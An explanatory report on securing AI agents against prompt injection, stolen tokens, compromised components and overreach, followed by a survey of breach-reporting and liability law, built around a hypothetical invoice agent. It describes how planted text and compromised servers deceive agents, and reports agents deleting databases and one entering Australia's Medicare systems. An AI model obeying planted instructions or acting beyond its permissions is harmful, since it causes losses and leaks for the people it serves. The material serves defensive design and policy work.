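Many of these designs fall back on asking a person for approval. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people who see many requests stop paying close attention to them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone does not show carelessness.

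In a controlled study, a research company had 1,053 paid testers work with the coding agent and replaced one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands but let 116 through. Anthropic sells the product and was arguing for the automated check. The testers worked in a test environment with none of their own data at risk, and might have been more careful with a real project. The study covers only coding, so it doesn't measure how often a clerk would approve a wrong payment. Even so, a refusal rate this low is a strong reason not to rely on human approval alone.

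People may pay more attention to fewer, broader questions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's proposed plans but only 3% of its requests to take individual actions, although some may just prefer a different plan. Frequent permission requests also lead people to turn them off, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with them disabled.

Designs that track where data came from can reduce how often an agent asks a person for approval, because software can approve the clearly safe actions. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, calculated that basic tracking cuts the approvals needed in AgentDojo by a factor of up to 1.5 without reducing the number of completed tasks. Their improved agent needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than an earlier design. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, their agent can ask the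 user once to vouch for the email instead of asking ten times. They counted the requests and assumed a person would approve them, so the study does not show whether people read requests more carefully when they see fewer.

### Limits, delays and recovery

A spending limit enforced by the bank or payment system caps the loss even if every earlier safeguard has failed. OpenAI advises putting each control as close as possible to the harm it prevents.

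A delay gives someone time to cancel an action, as Railway's 48-hour wait now does for deletions. A company could also hold the first payment to any new account for a day, although this would delay payments to honest new suppliers. The hold helps only if somebody checks the payment during that day.

Vetting a component means reviewing its code, its maker and what it can do before installing it. Pinning means installing one exact version and accepting updates only after another review. A one-time review might have approved the fake Postmark server, because its early versions were harmless, but pinning one of those versions would have kept out the malicious update. However, a pinned component misses security fixes until someone approves them, and pinning can't stop an outside firm from changing a server it runs on its own machines. OpenAI therefore recommends blocking any new action a connector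 gains until its owner has reviewed it.

Backups protect data from deletion only if the agent cannot delete them too. Access to backups should therefore require a credential that the agent does not hold and cannot find. Companies should also keep older versions, because if an agent changed a supplier's bank details in March and nobody noticed, every backup made since then will contain the wrong details. Backups cannot recover money or make leaked records private again.

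### The invoice agent, one safeguard at a time

Suppose the clerk's agent starts with permanent access to the mailbox, the accounts and the payment system. It finds suppliers' records through a server run by an outside firm. All four routes to harm are open. Each row of the table adds a safeguard and keeps the earlier ones, and a dash means the new safeguard makes no important difference.

| Safeguard added | Deceived agent | Stolen access | Compromised component | Overreach |
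|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistant model | Open, but less likely | Open | Open | Open |
| Input filter | Open, but less likely again | – | – | – |
| CaMeL, with account numbers only from company records | Cannot pay a stranger; may accept a false amount | – | – | Fewer improvised steps; the plan may be wrong |
| One-hour permission to read and pay this invoice | Less data within reach | Open for an hour, for one invoice | Open through the server's own access | Cannot pay other invoices |
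| Clerk's approval | Clerk may notice the amount | Thief can read but not pay | Clerk may notice a wrong account | Clerk may notice an error |
| Bank's €5,000 daily limit and one-day hold on new accounts | Loss capped | Loss capped if the thief gets approval | Money capped; data still open | Loss capped |
| Vetted and pinned components | – | – | Bad updates blocked in installed software, not in the outside server | – |
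| Separate backups | Altered records recoverable | Same | Same | Same |

The outside server is the most serious remaining weakness. CaMeL's rule accepts account numbers from the company's records, but the agent reads those records only through the server. A compromised server can return a stranger's account number, and CaMeL will treat that number as trustworthy. Kolluri and colleagues state that designs of this kind assume the tools can be trusted. The clerk would need to check the number against a contract or another independent source, because the same server would return the same false number again.

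The company could run its own copy of the server, which would let it pin the version and block the server's internet connections. Blocking them would also make it much harder for a compromised server to send suppliers' records to an outsider, which none of the payment controls prevents.

Even with all the safeguards in place, the agent can pay the right supplier the wrong amount if the clerk doesn't notice. The bank's limit keeps that loss below €5,000 a day. Anyone who steals the token can still read this supplier's invoice for up to an hour.

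### Withhold access or add layers?

Researchers and companies disagree about whether an agent should ever have a dangerous combination of access. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) argues for withholding it, so that once an agent has read untrusted input, it is "impossible" for that input to trigger any consequential action. The paper says general-purpose agents are unlikely to give reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current language models, and it recommends building more limited ones. Willison argues that a filter that catches 99% of attacks has failed, because attackers will look for the other 1%.

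Companies that sell agents mostly favour using several layers of safeguards. OpenAI writes that no single layer can establish that an action is safe, and warns that controls that make legitimate work difficult can drive staff to less supervised tools. In late October, Anthropic began making automated checks the default, in place of individual approvals, in most of its Claude apps for individuals and teams.

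Anthropic also commissioned a test of layered defences from Trajectory Labs, which tried 72 attack scenarios ten times each. With the automated checks on, no attack succeeded against any of three Claude models, but only 0.09% of attempts succeeded without them. The benefit was clearer for GPT-5.6 Sol, where OpenAI's automated review cut the success rate from 19% to 5.8%. Trajectory Labs had developed the attacks against an older Claude model, so attacks designed for these models and their checks might succeed more often.

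The value of extra layers depends on whether they fail on the same attacks. If $F$ is the event that an attack gets past the filter and $M$ the event that it deceives the model, the chance that it does both is

$$P(F \cap M) = P(F)\,P(M \mid F).$$

Suppose 8% of attacks get past the filter. If the model obeys 5% of those, 0.4% of all attacks succeed. But text that resembles an ordinary invoice may get past both, and if the model obeys half of the attacks the filter misses, 4% succeed. Adding another language model as a check is therefore likely to help less than adding a limit enforced by the bank, which works the same however persuasive the text is.

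Withholding access limits the work an agent can do every day, even though an attack may never come. CaMeL's results show that a strict design can reduce the amount of useful work an agent completes, although the loss is smaller with stronger models. Layered safeguards are therefore a reasonable choice for actions that someone can undo, such as drafting a reply or sorting invoices.

The two sides are closer than they first appear on actions that nobody can undo. OpenAI advises against relying on a model's judgement alone to prevent something that must never happen automatically, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Both positions imply that the clerk's agent should not be able to change a supplier's bank details after reading that supplier's email. They differ over whether the agent may reply to the supplier without approval. Because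 the agent has read text from outside the company and can see the company's accounts, its reply could leak other suppliers' details, which no limit or backup could recover. Until layered defences hold up against attackers who adapt to them, the company should have a person check such replies or deny the agent access to other suppliers' records.

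## Who must be told, and who pays?

Suppose the clerk's agent replies to one supplier and includes another's bank details. If the second supplier is a self-employed electrician, the account number is personal data, and European privacy law may require the company to report the leak. If it is a large manufacturer, the company may have no legal duty to report the mistake, although the contract between the two companies may require a warning.

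Reporting duties depend mainly on the type of data, who held it and how serious the harm is. Of the four rules in the table, only the EU AI Act's depends on whether AI was involved.

| Rule | Who reports | Threshold | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 33 | The organisation responsible for the personal data | Any breach, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware |
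| US health-privacy breach rule | Healthcare providers, health insurers and their contractors | Unsecured health information, unless compromise is improbable | 60 days after discovery |
| US securities disclosure, Form 8-K | Listed companies | The incident is material to investors | Four business days after deciding that it is material |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A "serious incident" | 15 days, or less for the gravest cases; in practice from December 2027 |

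### Personal data and patients' records

Under Article 33 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Notification of a personal data breach to the supervisory authority*, the "controller" must notify the regulator. The controller is the organisation that decides why and how to use the data. The clerk's company is the controller of its suppliers' details even if an outside vendor runs the agent. The vendor is a "processor", which must tell the company about a breach "without undue delay" but has no fixed deadline. The company's 72 hours start when the company itself becomes aware of the breach.

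Three days may not be enough to work out whether hidden text deceived the agent or the agent made a mistake. The company can report anyway, because Article 33 lets it supply information in phases. The company must also keep a record of every personal data breach, including those too minor to report.

Under the GDPR, a breach can be the accidental destruction of personal data as well as its theft. PocketOS's agent deleted car-rental bookings. If the GDPR applied to the company, that would count as a breach even though no outsider saw the data.

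US healthcare has a separate rule, *Breach Notification for Unsecured Protected Health Information* (2009), issued by the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS). It requires providers and insurers to notify HHS and the affected patients of a breach. A contractor that has a breach must notify the provider or insurer it works for. HHS's *Breach Notification Rule* allows at most 60 days to notify the department of a breach that affects 500 or more people.

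A hospital must notify unless an investigation finds a "low probability" of compromise, even if it sees no significant risk of harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *New HIPAA Regulations*. That test suits leaks, such as an agent emailing a patient's file to the wrong clinic, better than it suits altered records. If the hospital's own agent mistakenly deletes an allergy from a patient's file, the error could kill the patient, but the rule may not require any notice because nobody outside the hospital has seen the information.

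### What investors learn

Companies listed on US stock markets must disclose material cybersecurity incidents to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the markets regulator. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important, so the same leak can be material at a small company but not at a large one. Morrison Foerster's *Communicating with the SEC When Your Organization Suffers a Cybersecurity Incident* explains that the four-day limit for disclosure starts when the company decides an incident is material, not when it discovers the incident.

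Banking trade groups want to loosen these rules. Five of them petitioned the SEC in May 2025 to withdraw the incident requirement, and the SEC's *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025) is the public file of responses. In April 2026, SIFMA, which represents securities firms, also asked the SEC in its *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026) to rescind Item 106, which requires companies to describe each year how they manage cybersecurity risk.

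Listed companies must also describe their material risks, including those from AI, in regular filings. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compares these filings with what goes wrong, using 9,001 AI incidents from three public databases and 18,229 filings from 328 companies. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had made filings both before and after. Two Claude models sorted the incidents and the disclosed risks into 24 types, and a person checked samples of the results.

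In 950 of the 1,901 incidents, or half, the company disclosed that type of risk neither before the incident nor in its next filing. In another 845 it disclosed the risk both times, and in 99 it did so only afterwards. The companies themselves reported only 33 of the incidents.

Filings covered 67% of system failures, which include security vulnerabilities, but only 2% of harms to society such as disinformation. Allmendinger and colleagues infer that companies mostly disclose risks that could cost them money. The share of incidents whose type of risk had not been disclosed fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. Companies that only use AI, including most organisations that give an agent access to their email, had disclosed the risk beforehand in 24% of cases, compared with 58% for companies that supplied the system.

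Even the 50% match overstates disclosure, because the study counts a general warning as coverage. Meta's annual report of January 2026, for example, warns of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents". An investor would learn from this that such problems could happen, but not whether they had. The study also covers every kind of AI, including Tesla's driver assistance, so its percentages do not measure disclosure about agents. It leaves out companies with no SEC filings, such as OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the sample except Alphabet.

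### When does the AI Act's duty begin?

The EU's AI Act adds a reporting duty specific to AI. According to the European Commission's *Article 73*, the provider of a high-risk AI system, usually its developer, must report a serious incident to the national authority within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The limit is ten days if somebody has died and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. The initial report may be incomplete. Before informing the authorities, the provider must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. This restriction would help an investigator who wanted to rerun the agent.

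The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces this definition. A large leak of personal data might qualify as a breach of those obligations, but a leak of source code or the theft of €4,000 probably would not qualify at all. The system must also be high-risk. The Act lists software that filters job applications as high-risk, but not an ordinary invoice agent.

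Published guides give different start dates for the duty. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including performance monitoring requirement* lists the duty as in force since 2 August 2026. The Latvian central bank's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* gives 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

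The dates conflict because the amended Act starts the relevant rules at different times. Article 73 sits in a chapter that has applied since August 2026, but the rules that determine which systems are high-risk start only on the later dates. Until those rules apply, in December 2027 at the earliest, the Act classifies no system as high-risk, so providers have nothing to report. Older briefings, such as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents*, give August 2026 as the expected start date for the Commission's guidance on the reporting duty.

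Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models may have to report serious incidents sooner. Those that signed the EU's code of practice report them to the AI Office, part of the European Commission. BCLP's *The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives deadlines of two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach.

### When a stranger's agent breaks in

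None of these rules clearly requires a developer to warn an organisation whose system its agent has entered. OpenAI took 83 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare break-in. If the victim had been a European agency, the GDPR would have required the agency itself to report any breach of personal data within 72 hours of finding out about it. The agent is not known to have read any personal data, so the agency might have had nothing to report. If an agent did copy personal data, one could argue that its developer had become responsible for the copy, but Article 33 does not directly address that situation.

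The other rules fit no better. The health rule covers only healthcare organisations and their contractors. If the developer is publicly traded, securities disclosure informs its investors, but not the victim. The AI Act exempts research and testing before a product's release, except testing in real-world conditions. A research agent with live internet access acts on real websites, but its developer may never have meant to test it on them, so lawyers could argue either way about whether the exemption applies. The code of practice comes closest, but its reports go to the AI Office, not to the organisation with the security weakness.

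These duties may not apply to a leak of non-personal data, even when the victim knows about the leak. Source code, server settings and merger plans usually contain nothing about an identifiable person. An access token may also contain no personal data, although a thief can use it to reach thousands of people's records. The Drift thief searched the stolen Salesforce data for such credentials.

### Who bears a wrong payment?

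Suppose a customer in the United States gives an agent a banking password and asks it to pay a $400 bill, and the agent sends $4,000. The Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978 and its implementing regulation, Regulation E, limit how much consumers can lose to unauthorised transfers. A consumer who reports a lost or stolen card or code within two business days of learning of the loss bears at most $50, and one who reports it later can bear up to $500. Losses can exceed $500 if the consumer does not report an unauthorised transfer within 60 days after the bank sends the statement.

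A transfer is unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it without actual authority and the consumer gets no benefit from it. Under the Act, a transfer by someone to whom the consumer gave the card, code or other means of access does not count as unauthorised unless the consumer has told the bank that this person no longer has permission. A consumer who lends a card to a relative therefore usually bears the loss if the relative withdraws too much.

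A bank could argue that the agent is in the relative's position. The customer could answer that the exclusion applies to persons, not software, but this may not help, because if the agent is only a tool, the customer arguably initiated the transfer by using it. On either argument, the transfer falls outside the definition. Under these rules, losses from overreach may be the hardest to recover.

The customer has a much better case if a thief steals the agent's token, since the customer never gave the thief access. The case is harder if an attacker plants text that tricks the agent into making a payment, because the attacker had no authority to make it but the agent had the customer's password. Regulation E treats a transfer as unauthorised if the person who makes it obtained the means of access by fraud. The customer can argue that deceiving the agent is equivalent, and the bank can reply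 that the attacker never obtained the password. The Consumer Bankers Association's warning that customers who share passwords may lose some protection therefore applies better to an agent's mistakes than to theft.

These rules would not protect the clerk's company even in the United States, because they cover only accounts held for personal, family or household purposes. Under state commercial law, a business generally bears the loss from a payment if its bank followed an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure. An agent with valid credentials would normally pass such a check, regardless of what it had read in the supplier's email.

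### The airline and its chatbot

An agent can also cost its owner money by making a promise. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a case before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia, Moffatt had asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the discount after buying a ticket, which contradicted the airline's policy. Moffatt paid full price, and Air Canada then refused to refund the difference.

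The airline argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told Moffatt. The tribunal took this to suggest that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the argument. It found that the airline had negligently misled Moffatt, who had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer, and ordered the airline to pay about C$800, including interest and fees.

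The small-claims tribunal's reasoning about the chatbot, which only gave information, would apply at least as well to an agent that can act, although other courts do not have to follow it. If the clerk's agent tells a supplier that the company will pay early, the company is unlikely to avoid liability by blaming the agent. The supplier would still have to show that it reasonably relied on the message, which would be hard if it had planted the text that prompted the message.

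### Amazon v. Perplexity

Banks and shops also dispute whether a customer's permission is enough to let an agent into their systems. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser includes an agent that shops in users' password-protected Amazon accounts. Amazon complained that the agent did not identify itself, and sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US anti-hacking law, and a similar Californian law. Perplexity called Amazon's claim an "alarming expansion" of the US law, which it said Congress meant for "breaking and entering", according to Bloomberg Law's *Ninth Circuit Weighs AI Shopping Fraud Case* (2026).

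Amazon won at first, when a federal judge in California barred the agent from Amazon accounts on 9 March 2026 while the case continued. The judge found that users' permission did not replace Amazon's (Cooley, *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State, Federal Law*, 2026). *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), from the law firm Jones Day, describes the main precedent, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). After Facebook told a company to stop, the company kept using logins that Facebook's users had willingly shared. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that this was unauthorised access.

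The same appeals court lifted the ban on Perplexity on 4 August. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the court's reasoning depends on how the agent works. The agent takes screenshots of the browser on the user's own computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for the next step, and the user's computer then communicates with Amazon. Because Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon directly, the court held that the user had "accessed" Amazon's computers with the agent's help. In the Facebook case, by contrast, the defendant's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook.

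The court assessed only who was likely to win, and its decision leaves Amazon free to sue over its terms of service, so it does not establish a general right to send an agent anywhere. The court also noted that the result might differ for an agent that has more autonomy or contacts a website from its developer's servers. Two agents that do the same shopping could therefore have different legal positions because one runs in the customer's browser and the other in a data centre.

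The court's reasoning is also harder to apply to an agent that departs from its instructions. The court described a user who accessed Amazon to carry out specific acts, but an agent that obeys a planted instruction does something its user never chose. OpenAI could make little use of this reasoning in a case like the Medicare break-in, because no customer had sent that agent. A victim suing under the same US law would still have to prove that the developer accessed the system intentionally, and a request to research medical spending is poor evidence of that.

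### Contracts and insurance

A customer who loses money through an agent may try to recover it from the vendor, but software contracts commonly cap what a vendor owes. Suppose the clerk's company pays €6,000 a year for its agent, the contract limits liability to one year's fees, and the agent sends €50,000 to a stranger. Even if the vendor accepts that its product was at fault, the company can recover no more than €6,000 from it. Replit promised Lemkin a refund after its agent deleted the database, but a subscription refund does not replace 100 hours of work.

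Insurance cover for the rest can depend on the cause. A policy against computer crime may pay when a thief uses a stolen token, but not when the company's own agent pays the wrong supplier by mistake, because no crime occurred. A cyber policy may pay to restore data after an intrusion but not after an agent's error. An exclusion for every loss "arising from" AI could remove both kinds of cover. It could also lead to disputes over cases like Drift, where the thief took tokens from an AI product but the model did nothing. A company should check its policies against all four routes to harm before it connects an agent.

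### Rules still in draft

The European Commission has proposed extending the GDPR's deadline for reporting breaches from 72 to 96 hours and requiring reports only for higher-risk breaches, according to European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that the member states settled their negotiating position in October 2026 and that Parliament had not yet agreed its own. The states want national reporting portals, whereas the Commission proposed a single European one. The 72-hour rule applies until the institutions agree.

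An extra day would help a company that is still reading its agent's logs. The higher threshold would affect the public record more, because companies would no longer report small leaks to the authorities, such as one electrician's bank details in a misdirected reply. A regulator looking for an agent that makes the same small mistake at hundreds of companies would have fewer reports to work from.

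Information Age reports that the Medicare break-in has strengthened the Australian government's case for dedicated AI safety legislation in 2027. To prevent another long delay in disclosure, the law would have to require developers to tell the owner of any system their agents enter without permission, within a fixed time and even if the agent read no personal data.
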